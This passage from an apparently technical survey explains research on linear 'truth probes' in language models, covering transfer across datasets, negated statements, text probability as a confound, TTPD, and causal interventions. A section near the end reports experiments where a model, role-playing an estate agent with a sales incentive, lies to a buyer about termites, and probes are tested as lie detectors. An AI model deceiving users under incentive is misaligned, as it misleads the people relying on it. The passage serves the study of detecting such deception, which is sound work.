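Bayes' rule turns the premises into a calculation. The numbers here are only an illustration, since nobody has measured them. Suppose that before any transfer test impostors are 20 to 1 ahead, meaning that the probe is 20 times as likely to read some impostor as to read truth. Suppose also that a probe for truth passes any given dataset with probability 0.9 and a probe for an impostor with probability 0.3. Each pass then changes the odds in the same way:

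odds after the pass = odds before it × 0.3 / 0.9

The first two columns of odds and probabilities below assume that the datasets are independent, so an impostor that passes one still has only a 0.3 chance of passing the next. The last column assumes that all three datasets share one confound.

| Passes | Impostors to truth, independent datasets | Probability of truth | Impostors to truth, shared confound |
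|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 1 | 5% | 20 to 1 |
| 1 | 6.7 to 1 | 13% | 6.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 2.2 to 1 | 31% | 6.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.74 to 1 | 57% | 6.7 to 1 |

A probe that passes three independent datasets is slightly more likely than not to track truth. If the datasets share a confound, a probe that tracks the confound and passes the first dataset will also pass the other two. If it is as certain to pass them as a probe that tracks truth, the later passes don't distinguish between the two, and the probability of truth stays at 13 per cent, where it was after the first pass. City statements and their Spanish translations are a real example of datasets that share a confound, in this case text probability.

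So the strength of the evidence depends on the variety of confounds rather than the number of datasets. In this illustration, two datasets that break different confounds are better evidence than ten that share one. A paper that reports transfer to many datasets should therefore also report which confounds change between them. Without this information, readers have little basis for choosing between the two columns of odds.

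The figure of 0.9 may also be too high, since the example with association showed that a probe can contain a good deal of truth and still fail. At 0.9, a failure is strong evidence against truth. Truth fails with probability 0.1 and an impostor with probability 0.7, so one failure multiplies the odds against truth by 7, and a probe with two passes and one failure is back at about 16 to 1 against. If imperfect fitting lowers truth's pass rate to 60 per cent, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.75. Passes also become weaker evidence, and three of them still leave the odds at 2.5 to 1 against truth.

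The starting odds depend on how many truth-like features a model has, and guesses in the discussion of CCS ranged from a handful (two to eight) to 2 to the power of hundreds. If there are eight equally likely candidates and one is truth, the odds start at 7 to 1 in favor of an impostor, and two independent passes are enough to make truth more likely than not. With 2^100 candidates, it takes 64 passes. The larger guess probably overstates the number of real rivals, because it counts every direction that satisfies the consistency condition, and many of those may give nearly the same answers. Still, 20 to 1 is only a convenient figure between these extremes.

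### The impostor that always passes, and the reply from simplicity

The strongest objection to the argument is that it gives all impostors the same chance of failing. Suppose that 19 of the 20 parts are ordinary impostors and the other is an impostor that agrees with truth on every dataset anyone has labelled. Three independent passes reduce the 19 parts to 0.70, but the other part stays at 1 because this impostor passes exactly as often as truth. The odds are now 1.70 to 1 against truth, and a hundred more passes would only bring them down to 1 to 1.

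Adding datasets of the same sort cannot help with this, so a reply has to give a reason to think such an impostor was unlikely from the start. A commenter on a post by Burns about CCS did not see other truth-like features as a big problem if researchers can find a very simple representation of truth. The commenter argued that a linear probe is much simpler than a procedure for calculating answers that look true, and that stricter consistency checks should easily rule out anything less elaborate than such a procedure.

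Transfer tests could replace those stricter checks. An impostor that only correlates with truth in certain texts will eventually fail on some dataset. One that never fails has to depend on working out what is true, or at least what would pass for true, in every case. That seems like a complicated thing to find along a single direction. The argument from simplicity therefore applies to exactly the impostors that the argument from transfer does not rule out.

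The argument is weak here because a linear probe shows only that a feature is simple to read. The model may have used dozens of layers to compute it. Truth itself would take a lot of computation, since the model has to recall facts about Baghdad to work out whether Baghdad is in Iraq, yet the result can end up along one direction. An elaborate imitation of truth could also end up along one direction. The probe's simplicity counts against the imitation only if models tend not to store the results of such computations this way.

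The most worrying feature that could be mistaken for truth may be a simple one. A language model learns to predict text that people write, so it would naturally represent what a person would say. In his reply to the commenter, Burns suspected that "truth of what a human would say" was roughly linear in the models of the time, and gave this as the likely reason linear probes worked so well. The commenter also thought it unsurprising that a model would have clean features very close to what it is about to output. Both features are useful for predicting text. The first agrees with truth wherever people are right, and the second wherever the model's answers are right.

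The two also disagreed about models that contain knowledge people lack. The commenter found it much less clear why such a model would represent the truth of ordinary sentences very simply, but gave better than even odds that telling the truth would remain simpler than the alternatives, at least for some time past human level. Burns put the probability that future models would represent truth much as existing ones represent sentiment at about 75 to 80 per cent. Most of that probability came from cases where researchers first adapt the model, for example with a suitable prompt or a change in training.

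These are guesses about future models, and neither person offered a measurement. But they show that the argument depends on how simply a model represents truth compared with its closest rivals, as well as on transfer. If truth has a simple representation and its rivals do not, passing a few well-chosen transfer tests could be convincing. If "what a person would say" is just as simple, simplicity is no reason to prefer either explanation, and only a dataset on which people are wrong can distinguish them.

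### What each kind of score supports

An AUROC near 1 on the new dataset shows that the frozen direction has a component that correlates with truth in both datasets. This is evidence for truth to the extent that other features that could plausibly be mistaken for it would have failed on the new dataset. It does not show that the direction represents only truth. In the first row of the example with association, the probe's direction is (4, 2), about 27 degrees from truth, and the AUROC is still 1. A dataset on which association is stronger relative to truth could reveal the mixture.

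Good transfer also does not mean that the model has only one kind of truth direction. Ying and colleagues argue that a model can have other directions that work in only a single domain, even when transfer scores are high and the directions of different probes are very similar. In their view, a probe fitted to one domain may combine general and narrow directions, as happens with truth and association in the example.

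If a probe scores near 0.5 on a new dataset, the natural next step is to fit a fresh probe on part of that dataset and test it on the rest. If the fresh probe does well, the activations separate true from false statements in that dataset, but along a different direction. A general direction may still exist, since Ying and colleagues found one that worked across all their datasets by fitting on all of them together. If the fresh probe also scores at chance, the model may not have learned the relevant facts, or may not represent the statements' truth linearly at that layer.

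A chance score can also be the average of two clear results. Suppose half the statements in a test set are plain and half are negated, and a probe gives every plain statement the right score and every negated one the reverse. A random true statement then scores higher than a random false one a quarter of the time, ties with it half the time, and scores lower the remaining quarter, so the AUROC is 0.5. The AUROC would be 1 on the plain statements alone and 0 on the negated ones alone. Researchers who mix several kinds of statement in one test set should report results for each kind separately.

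A score well below 0.5 is also a failed transfer, but it gives a clue to what the probe has learned, as it did with the negated city statements. In another case, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. They counted true statements in this setting as lies, because the user expects false ones. A probe fitted to these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth.

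A probe that had learned only factual truth would have learned it with the sign reversed, so it would score near 0 on ordinary statements. A probe that had learned only whether a statement meets the user's expectations would score near 1, assuming that users ordinarily expect true statements. A score of 0.28 suggests a mixture in which factual truth has more weight, though the score alone is not enough to confirm this. Reversing the probe's sign would raise the score to 0.72, but the researcher would need labels from the new dataset to know to do this, and no such labels exist for claims that nobody can check.

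## Transfer across topics, and the separation of truth from probable text

By 2023, truth probes had repeatedly failed outside their training data. One earlier set failed on statements containing "not", and CCS probes had similar problems. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark tested whether a language model has one representation of truth for many topics and sentence forms, or whether such probes had only found features that correlate with truth.

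### Easy statements in many forms

The study uses 11 datasets of true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark wrote eight of them from templates. These eight contain statements about the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words, negations of those statements, comparisons of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", and pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or".

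The statements are deliberately easy, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". If a model hasn't learned whether a statement is true, its activations cannot contain the answer, and a failed transfer would be little evidence about truth directions. Marks, who speaks Spanish, manually removed words with several good translations.

Marks and Tegmark made each half of an "and" statement true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), independently of the other half. The combined statement is then true with probability 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2. If each half were true with probability 1/2, only a quarter of the combined statements would be true.

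The remaining three datasets come from earlier research and are much messier. They contain claims about companies, facts about people and places, and general claims that human raters labelled. One statement labelled true is "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable". Marks and Tegmark used these datasets only to test whether a direction found on tidier statements would still work.

### Choosing a layer without looking at transfer

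Marks and Tegmark chose which activations to use based on the patching experiment with Chicago and Toronto. They took the deepest of the influential activations over the end of the statement, which in LLaMA-2-13B is the layer 15 activation over the full stop. This avoids picking a layer by its transfer scores.

Reading activations over the full stop is less secure for the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B. The model gathered information about the whole statement there for city statements but not for Spanish translations, which later became the main test of transfer. The full stop was still a better place to look than the last word, where the main differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, all statements ending in "China" formed a group whether they were true or false.

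In the probing experiments, the models received each statement on its own, without the words "This statement is:" or any examples. They therefore computed whatever the probes found without being asked to judge the statement.

### From numbers to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to four sets of statements: city statements alone, city statements with their negations, "larger than" statements alone, and "larger than" with "smaller than" statements. The two combined sets should largely cancel features such as close association, as in the previous section's worked example. They used difference of means and logistic regression on every set, plus CCS on the combined sets, and tested the probes on all the other datasets.

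In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, probes fitted to both kinds of number comparison classified over 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly, whichever method produced the probe. This was the most striking result because the comparisons and translations share almost no vocabulary and require different skills, ordering numbers and knowing Spanish.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of this a classifier could achieve from the wording alone by fitting classifiers to short sequences of words and characters, without using a language model. On held-out "larger than" statements, such a classifier reached 99 per cent accuracy. Phrases such as "than fifty" usually mark a true statement in this dataset, because nearly all its other numbers are larger than those in the fifties. A probe's high score on held-out number comparisons is therefore almost no evidence that it detects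 truth. Garg then applied the same kind of classifier across datasets and compared it with the published difference-of-means probes.

| Fitted to | Tested on | Wording alone | LLaMA-2-13B probe | LLaMA-2-70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both number comparisons | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities and their negations | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |
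| Cities only | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |

In the first two rows, the wording doesn't help, so the probes must rely on something the language model adds. The third row shows why the choice of fitting data matters. Every verbal clue to the truth of a "larger than" statement points the wrong way for "smaller than", so the wording classifier gets everything wrong, and the smaller model's probe does almost as badly. A probe fitted to "larger than" alone had apparently learned something close to "the first number is bigger". The last row shows a failure on negated statements, which the next section explains.

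Adding opposites to the fitting data improved average transfer for both cities and numbers. For cities, most of the improvement came on negated translations, which could mean only that the probe had seen the word "not" during fitting. The improvement for numbers is harder to explain this way, since none of the other datasets contains anything like "smaller than". It fits the idea that opposites cancel features that would otherwise distort the direction. However, one of the two researchers reported in an online discussion that adding negated statements usually made transfer to plain statements slightly worse.

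Average transfer was better in the two larger models than in LLaMA-2-7B. This fits Marks and Tegmark's suggestion that larger models represent more abstract features. They point out that even if larger models know more facts, that alone does not explain why a direction from one dataset should work on another. Despite the better average, the probe fitted to cities alone got worse on negated cities as model size increased, falling from 75 to 37 per cent. Marks and Tegmark also could not explain why the difference-of-means probe fitted to cities and their negations performed poorly overall in the largest model, although it scored 99 per cent on negated translations.

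### Ruling out probable text

Language models learn by predicting text, so a probe that appears to detect truth may instead be detecting how probable the text is. The result for Spanish translations doesn't rule this out, because truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95 in that dataset.

Marks and Tegmark tested this explanation by fitting probes to their non-factual texts with likely or unlikely endings. These probes were accurate on the Spanish translations but did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where true statements tend to be improbable. For negated city statements, for example, the correlation between truth and text probability is −0.63, compared with 0.85 for plain city statements.

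By contrast, the probes fitted to cities and their negations reached 96 and 99 per cent on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89. Jayabahu gives the general rule that researchers need cases where the candidate explanations predict different results to establish what a probe measures. Truth and probable text predict very different results on negated translations, so the high scores are evidence that the probes track truth.

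The result on negated translations is also stronger evidence than the failure of the likely-text probes, because it does not depend on how well those probes capture text probability. The probes were trained on texts whose last token was likely or unlikely. Factual statements end in a full stop, which is predictable whether the statement is true or false. A likely-text probe could therefore fail on factual statements because it detects how likely the latest token is, rather than how likely the whole text is.

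So the experiments rule out one specific alternative to truth, a feature that measures only how probable the text is. A direction that mixes truth with some text probability could still pass the tests, as the worked example with association showed. The direction could also track another feature that agrees with truth even on negated statements, such as whether a statement is commonly believed.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* offers one explanation of why a model trained only to predict text might represent truth separately from probability. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, then knowing whether a text has been accurate so far helps to predict what comes next. A one-layer model trained on such data learned individual facts first and developed a linear separation between true and false much later.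 This shows that training on prediction can produce a truth direction, although large models may acquire theirs in some other way.

Text probability can still affect how well a truth probe works. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) compares the AUROC of truth probes on reworded statements with the statements' perplexity, a measure of how improbable they are under the model. The probes generally separated true statements from false ones less well as perplexity rose. So even a probe that detects something other than probability may be unreliable on unusual wording, which would be a problem for anyone using it on unfamiliar claims.

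### Pushing activations along the direction

Transfer shows that a direction correlates with truth, but not whether the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark tested this by changing activations. They gave the model two labelled examples about Spanish words, followed by a new statement and the words "This statement is:". When the new statement was false, they added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the statement. If the model uses that direction to judge truth, it should then answer TRUE. When the statement was true, they subtracted the direction.

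They measured the result with the normalised indirect effect. Let D be the probability of the answer TRUE minus the probability of the answer FALSE, averaged over many statements. For changes from false to true, the effect is:

NIE = (D for altered false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means that the intervention changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it made the model label false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. For example, suppose D is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the intervention raises D for the false statements to 0.5. The effect is then (0.5 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.79.

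These are some of the results for difference-of-means directions in LLaMA-2-13B:

| Direction fitted to | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Both number comparisons | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

In the first row, a direction found on city statements almost completely reversed the model's judgements about Spanish words. Alone, this looks like excellent evidence for a truth direction, but the other two rows make it much less convincing. The direction from number comparisons classifies 97 per cent of the same Spanish statements correctly, yet it has a weaker effect than the direction from likely text, which does worse than chance on other datasets.

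Marks and Tegmark suggest that the correlation of 0.95 between truth and text probability on Spanish translations may explain this. If true translations are also the probable ones, then making a statement look more probable to the model could make it answer TRUE. The intervention would then have the same weakness as the transfer from numbers to Spanish, because the statements used don't separate truth from text probability. Negated translations would be a better choice, since making them look more probable and making them look more true should have opposite effects, but the published interventions cover only plain translations.

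The separation between truth and probable text is somewhat clearer in LLaMA-2-70B. The likely-text direction had an effect of 0.68 from false to true but only 0.27 from true to false, compared with 0.81 and 0.95 for the direction from cities and their negations. But the likely-text direction's effect from false to true was still slightly larger than the 0.66 for the direction from number comparisons.

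Another complication concerns the comparison between fitting methods. Difference of means had a larger effect than logistic regression and CCS in seven of eight conditions, and Marks and Tegmark conclude that it finds directions more involved in the model's outputs. But the size of the push also varied. They scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. For difference of means, this requires adding the full vector μ⁺ − μ⁻. For a direction w at an angle φ to that vector, the required push has length:

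|μ⁺ − μ⁻| × cos φ

This is never longer than the full difference, and at 60 degrees it is half as long. The push was therefore always smaller with logistic regression than with difference of means on the same data. That may explain some of logistic regression's weaker effect, but measuring how much would require an experiment with pushes of equal length.

Later work further weakens the link between transfer and causal effect. Ying and colleagues found that directions specific to one kind of truth raised a model's confidence in correct answers, while the direction that worked across all their datasets slightly reduced performance. A direction can evidently predict truth across datasets without contributing much to the model's answers. Interventions are a useful second test of whether a model uses a feature, but they do not establish whether that feature is truth.

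### Many probes and many datasets

The datasets in *The Geometry of Truth* share a deliberately simple style. A forum post, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, compares a wider range on Llama-2-13b-chat, using 18 datasets from three papers. The tasks include judging film reviews, answering science questions and comparing numbers. The post fits probes to each dataset with eight methods at ten layers, about 1,500 probes in total, and tests each probe on every dataset.

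The post measures "recovered accuracy", a probe's accuracy on a dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe fitted to that dataset. From layer 13 onwards, 36 per cent of the probes had an average recovered accuracy above 80 per cent. The best probe, fitted by difference of means on the task of choosing which of two topics fits a text, averaged 92.8 per cent.

These percentages are hard to interpret without the reference accuracies behind them. On a two-choice dataset, guessing recovers 53 per cent of the best probe's accuracy if that probe scores 95 per cent, but 80 per cent if it scores only 62.5. When a reader raised this objection, the author replied that the reference accuracies had "seemed sensible", but the post does not list them. The author also chose the probe that recovered 92.8 per cent by comparing probes on other questions from the same datasets, so that figure is probably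 somewhat too high for a new dataset.

The pattern of transfer may be more informative than the averages. When the author grouped datasets by how well probes transferred between them, the groups matched the three source papers. Datasets from the same paper share a prompt format, and in one paper every prompt ends with a phrase about the plausibility of the answer. Transfer within a group may partly reflect this shared format, so it is weaker evidence of a truth direction than transfer between groups.

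To check whether the probes measured only how probable the text was, the author tested them on TruthfulQA, a question set whose false answers include common misconceptions that sound likely. By this check, 94.6 per cent of the probes with more than 80 per cent recovered accuracy measured more than likelihood. One reader questioned the dataset's labels, which include an approved answer to the question of whether the respondent is conscious. The author also doubted that TruthfulQA could distinguish truth from what people think. Many of the probes did worse on it than careful prompting of the model.

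In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Junteng Liu and colleagues first fitted a logistic regression probe to TruthfulQA alone, using LLaMA2-7b-chat. It reached 82 per cent accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54 per cent on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50. They then fitted probes to 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other kinds (short-answer questions, summaries and sentence completion).

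| Method | Average accuracy on new kinds of task |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 70.5% |
| Logistic regression | 69.2% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 64.8% |
| Probability of the answer | 60.9% |

Liu and colleagues also found that ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, while adding more kinds of task generally improved the results. One would expect this if the main difficulty is confounds specific to each dataset, which a new kind of task can remove.

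Seventy per cent is modest for a direction described as universal, but poor transfer is not the main reason. When the researchers added training examples from the eight test datasets themselves, the difference-of-means probe improved by only about one point. Logistic regression improved by ten points, so the activations contained more usable information about those datasets. The probe also combined outputs from several attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens, so the study does not show that any single layer has a truth direction this good.

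GPT-4 wrote the false answers for four of the eight test datasets, so a probe might have detected GPT-4's style instead of falsehood. Averages over all eight datasets would not reveal this, but the results for each dataset suggest that it did not happen. The difference-of-means method averages 69.4 per cent on the four datasets with GPT-4's answers and 71.5 per cent on the other four. If GPT-4's style explained much of the success, the first figure should be clearly higher.

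### Results in later models

The same method did better on Mistral-7B, a different model of similar size, where difference of means averaged 77 per cent on the new kinds of task. On LLaMA2-13b-chat it averaged 74 per cent, only about one point better than asking the model. The accuracy of asking rose by about 8 points from the 7B to the 13B LLaMA model, and the probe's by only about 3.

Ying and colleagues extended the test well beyond simple facts. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe fitted to any one of their five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four. One fictional truth is "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", and one ethical truth is "I told the jury the correct information". A language model wrote the statements for four of the kinds, so those four could share a style. The ethical statements came from an existing dataset, so transfer to and from them is a better test. But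 the label "true" on the jury sentence means that the behavior is acceptable, so the shared feature may be broader than factual truth.

Small recent models give less consistent results. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted probes for correctness to each of three datasets and measured how far they beat always guessing the more common label. For a Llama model, the average margin fell only from 18.9 percentage points on the original dataset to 15.2 on the others. For a Gemma and a Qwen model, the transferred probes did worse on average than always guessing the more common label. Good transfer in one model family therefore does little to guarantee good transfer in another.

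A probe that scores very high on its original dataset can still rank answers in reverse on another. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.87 on TruthfulQA for every model tested with at least a billion parameters. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, transferred probes scored between 0.51 and 0.76. On HaluEval, which contains invented answers, most scored between 0.18 and 0.33, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones.

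## Transfer to negated statements and logical combinations

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value and changes almost nothing else, so negation is a demanding test for a truth probe. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) applied this test to probes that already transferred well across topics, and most did worse than chance.

### Probes that failed on "not"

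Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers that can pick up more complicated patterns than a linear probe. They fitted it to activations from three late layers of LLaMA-30b, read at the last word of each statement. The statements came from seven datasets on subjects such as animals, companies and chemical elements, and nearly all were affirmative. Probes fitted to six of the datasets correctly classified 69 to 97 per cent of the statements in the remaining one.

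The test statements were negated science facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and negated statements about companies.

| Layer | Science facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, wider fitting data | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, wider fitting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 83% | 41% | 53% | 72% | 56% | 57% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% | 77% | 46% | 63% |
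| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% | 74% | 43% | 60% |

Even the wider fitting data, which included the affirmative versions of the test statements and negated statements from the other topic, raised accuracy to 63 per cent at most.

About half the negated statements were true, so a probe that labelled every statement true would still get about half of them right. A badly placed threshold therefore cannot explain an accuracy of 37 per cent. To score that low, a probe must label false statements as true more often than it does true statements, so its ranking must be at least partly reversed. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but stops doing so when the data change even slightly.

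The results with wider fitting data are weaker evidence against truth directions than they appear. For the test on negated facts, the fitting data contained 550 negated statements and about 16,000 statements from the original datasets. A probe could classify nearly all of these statements correctly without accounting for "not".

CCS did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on contrast pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, again with LLaMA-30b. The loss fell to between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy stayed between 50 and 57 per cent, where 50 is the minimum because each probe is scored with whichever sign gives the higher accuracy. At two of the three layers, the probes had learned to detect negation. At layer 56, for example, they gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01. Normalisation is meant to prevent this by giving both groups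 the same mean activation, which forces a linear probe to give them the same average score. The probes behind these figures had a hidden layer, so this constraint did not apply to them.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that consistency could not isolate truth even if the training worked. For any statement x and any property P:

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

A probe could therefore give a statement the probability that it is "true and commonly believed", and its probabilities for a contrast pair could still add up to 1, but only if it applied a different rule to the negation. Suppose most people wrongly think that Sydney is the capital of Australia. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is then true but not commonly believed, so it gets 0. Its negation must get 1 for the probabilities to add up to 1, even though it is false and therefore not "true and commonly believed" either.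 A probe that detected the same feature in both texts would give 0 to both and fail the consistency test.

Another of their examples, "believed by most people", avoids this problem as long as most people have a view on the matter. This single rule assigns 0 to the statement about Canberra and 1 to its negation.

### A second direction that ignores "not"

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation for the failure on negated statements. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let the polarity p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation for a statement in dataset i as:

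activation ≈ μᵢ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μᵢ is the mean activation of dataset i, t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose relation to truth depends on polarity. Affirmative and negated statements on a topic form separate datasets, each with its own mean. Least squares finds the t_G and t_P that best fit the activations, given the truth and polarity labels.

The four statements about Baghdad show what t_P encodes.

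| Statement | τ | p | τ·p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Baghdad is in Iraq | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The city of Baghdad is in China | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| The city of Baghdad is not in China | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| The city of Baghdad is not in Iraq | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The product τ·p is 1 when the statement mentions Iraq and −1 when it mentions China. So t_P encodes whether the statement would be true without the "not". The feature that Marks and Tegmark proposed, close association between a city and a country, would behave the same way.

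A difference of means fitted to affirmative statements finds the direction t_G + t_P, because true and false affirmative statements differ by 2(t_G + t_P). True and false negated statements differ by 2(t_G − t_P). Along the fitted direction, the gap between them is:

(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The cross terms cancel, so this holds whether or not t_G and t_P are at right angles. As in the earlier example with truth and association, the sign of this gap determines the outcome. The ranking is correct if t_G is longer, at chance if the two are equally long, and inverted if t_P is longer.

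That example left out the variation among individual statements, which makes real results less extreme. Suppose t_G and t_P are at right angles, and scores along any direction of length 1 are normally distributed around their group's mean with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the gap between the group means divided by √2.

| Length of t_G | Length of t_P | Fitted direction, affirmative | Fitted direction, negated | t_G alone, either polarity |
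|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.76 |

The score on affirmative statements is the same in every row, so a researcher cannot tell from affirmative statements alone, however many there are, whether the probe will work on negated ones. In the last row, t_G alone would score much worse on the fitting data than the mixture does, so a fitting method that optimizes for accuracy will tend to produce the mixture.

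In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured a case like the one in the last row, using Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. The direction from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on affirmative statements about new facts and 0.08 on negated ones, where the general direction scored 0.95. The truth directions for the two polarities had a cosine of −0.415, an angle of about 115 degrees. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, t_P must be about 1.6 times as long as t_G to produce that angle.

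Vicidomini also looked for the direction that dominates the differences between true and false statements in this model, using pairs that included both polarities but no polarity labels. That direction had a cosine of 0.96 with t_P, the direction that ignores "not", and only 0.16 with t_G.

The relative lengths of t_P and t_G also change with depth. Poulis and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, t_P is longer in the early layers, where their city probe was inverted, matches t_G near layer 12, and then shrinks. The formula could also explain why the city probe scored 37 per cent on negated cities in LLaMA-2-70B, if t_P was longer than t_G at the layer used. It does not explain why the larger model would have a longer t_P.

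### New topics, compound statements and German

Bürger and colleagues worked mainly with layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, where the activations for true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. Their data contained affirmative and negated statements on six topics. They held out one topic at a time, fitted a classifier to equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements from the other five, and tested it on the held-out topic.

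"Truth is Universal" compares three standard methods with a new one, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). TTPD first estimates t_G, the general truth direction. It then fits another direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, and uses a statement's position along that direction to adjust the threshold, because the two polarities need slightly different thresholds. The paper later applies the same methods to lies told in role-play.

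| Method | Accuracy on new topics | Accuracy on clear role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Difference of means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

On new topics, TTPD has no advantage over ordinary logistic regression. A balanced mix of affirmative and negated statements seems enough to overcome the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found, at least on statements this simple. Like them, CCS was tested here on pairs made of a statement and its negation, and it reached 84.8 per cent accuracy, so such pairs do not make CCS fail in every model. Its accuracy varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

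Some of the remaining errors come from TTPD's threshold, which was set on the other topics and did not transfer to cities. The direction t_G did transfer and ranked the city statements perfectly, but about 200 of them, all false, fell on the wrong side of the threshold.

The fitting data for the next tests contained only plain and negated English statements. The test statements either joined two claims with "and" or "or", or were German translations. TTPD did better than logistic regression and CCS on the compound statements, and its accuracy in German was only a few percentage points below its accuracy in English. The German result is evidence against TTPD relying on features tied to particular English words, although the translations cover only the first 50 statements of each dataset.

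Bürger and colleagues also measured how the fitting data affects a single direction. Adding negated statements to affirmative ones improved the direction's AUROC on "and" and "or" statements, while adding compound statements as well made little further difference. One would expect negated statements to help on a different sentence form if they cancel t_P, leaving a direction closer to t_G.

Number comparisons behaved differently from negations. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along t_G but not along t_P, so the model does not seem to represent "smaller" as a negated "larger". TTPD classified 98 and 99 per cent of them correctly, although its training data included no such statements.

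### What remains outside the two directions

Bürger and colleagues investigated how many directions truth occupies by averaging the activations for true and false statements separately in each dataset, then applying principal component analysis to the averages. When they included both affirmative and negated statements, two components explained just over 60 per cent of the variance and lined up almost exactly with t_G and t_P. Adding compound and German statements did not produce a third large component. The researchers found similar pairs of directions in five other models, including Gemma-2-27B-Instruct and LLaMA2-13B-chat.

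Almost 40 per cent of the variance related to truth still lies outside t_G and t_P, and another experiment partly explains it. After t_G and t_P were projected out of the activations, a new direction fitted to what was left still separated true and false city statements, but it failed on other topics. The activations therefore contain features that correlate with truth only within a topic, and a probe trained on city statements can use them to score well without transferring. Mixing many topics in equal numbers makes such features less useful to the fit, for the same reason that mixing polarities makes t_P less useful.

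One result in this experiment fits the two-direction account less well. When the fitting data also contained "and" statements about cities, the new direction transferred to compound statements on other topics. Compound statements therefore involve some further structure that is shared across topics. Bürger and colleagues consider it minor because it adds little to accuracy.

### Lies in role-play

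The role-play test differs most from the fitting data. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent, and a buyer asks whether the house has bugs. In one version of the prompt, the house has termites and the agent has a sales target to meet, while in the other the house has no infestation. The test has 26 such scenarios, each with two versions. The model wrote four replies to each version, and Bürger sorted the 208 replies by hand.

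TTPD's 93.8 per cent covers only the 104 replies that he judged to be clearly truthful or clearly lies, half of the total. On 18 ambiguous lies, its accuracy was 59 per cent. Logistic regression caught only 57 per cent of the clear lies, although it had done slightly better than TTPD on new topics.

Since the model mostly lied when it had an incentive to, the classifiers might have detected the incentive instead of the lie. Bürger and colleagues checked the honest replies to prompts with an incentive, which an incentive detector should mostly classify as lies. TTPD classified 82 per cent of them as truthful, and difference of means all of them, but the researchers warn that there were only six such replies. Another confound is that the prompt mentions the termites, so a lie contradicts earlier text. A probe that detects such contradictions would do well here without detecting truth in general.

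### Does the failure lie in the probe or in the model?

Levinstein and Herrmann had blamed the probes, but Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that some models lack a consistent truth direction. They used the same six topics, with small corrections to ambiguous wording. For each topic, they trained four kinds of probe (three linear and one neural network) on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations.

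| Model | Topics with successful transfer, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that consistent truth directions emerge only in capable models, and found that the choice of probe mattered little from Llama-2-13B-chat upwards. As a control, they gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights. The probes then had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so the probes alone did not produce the separation.

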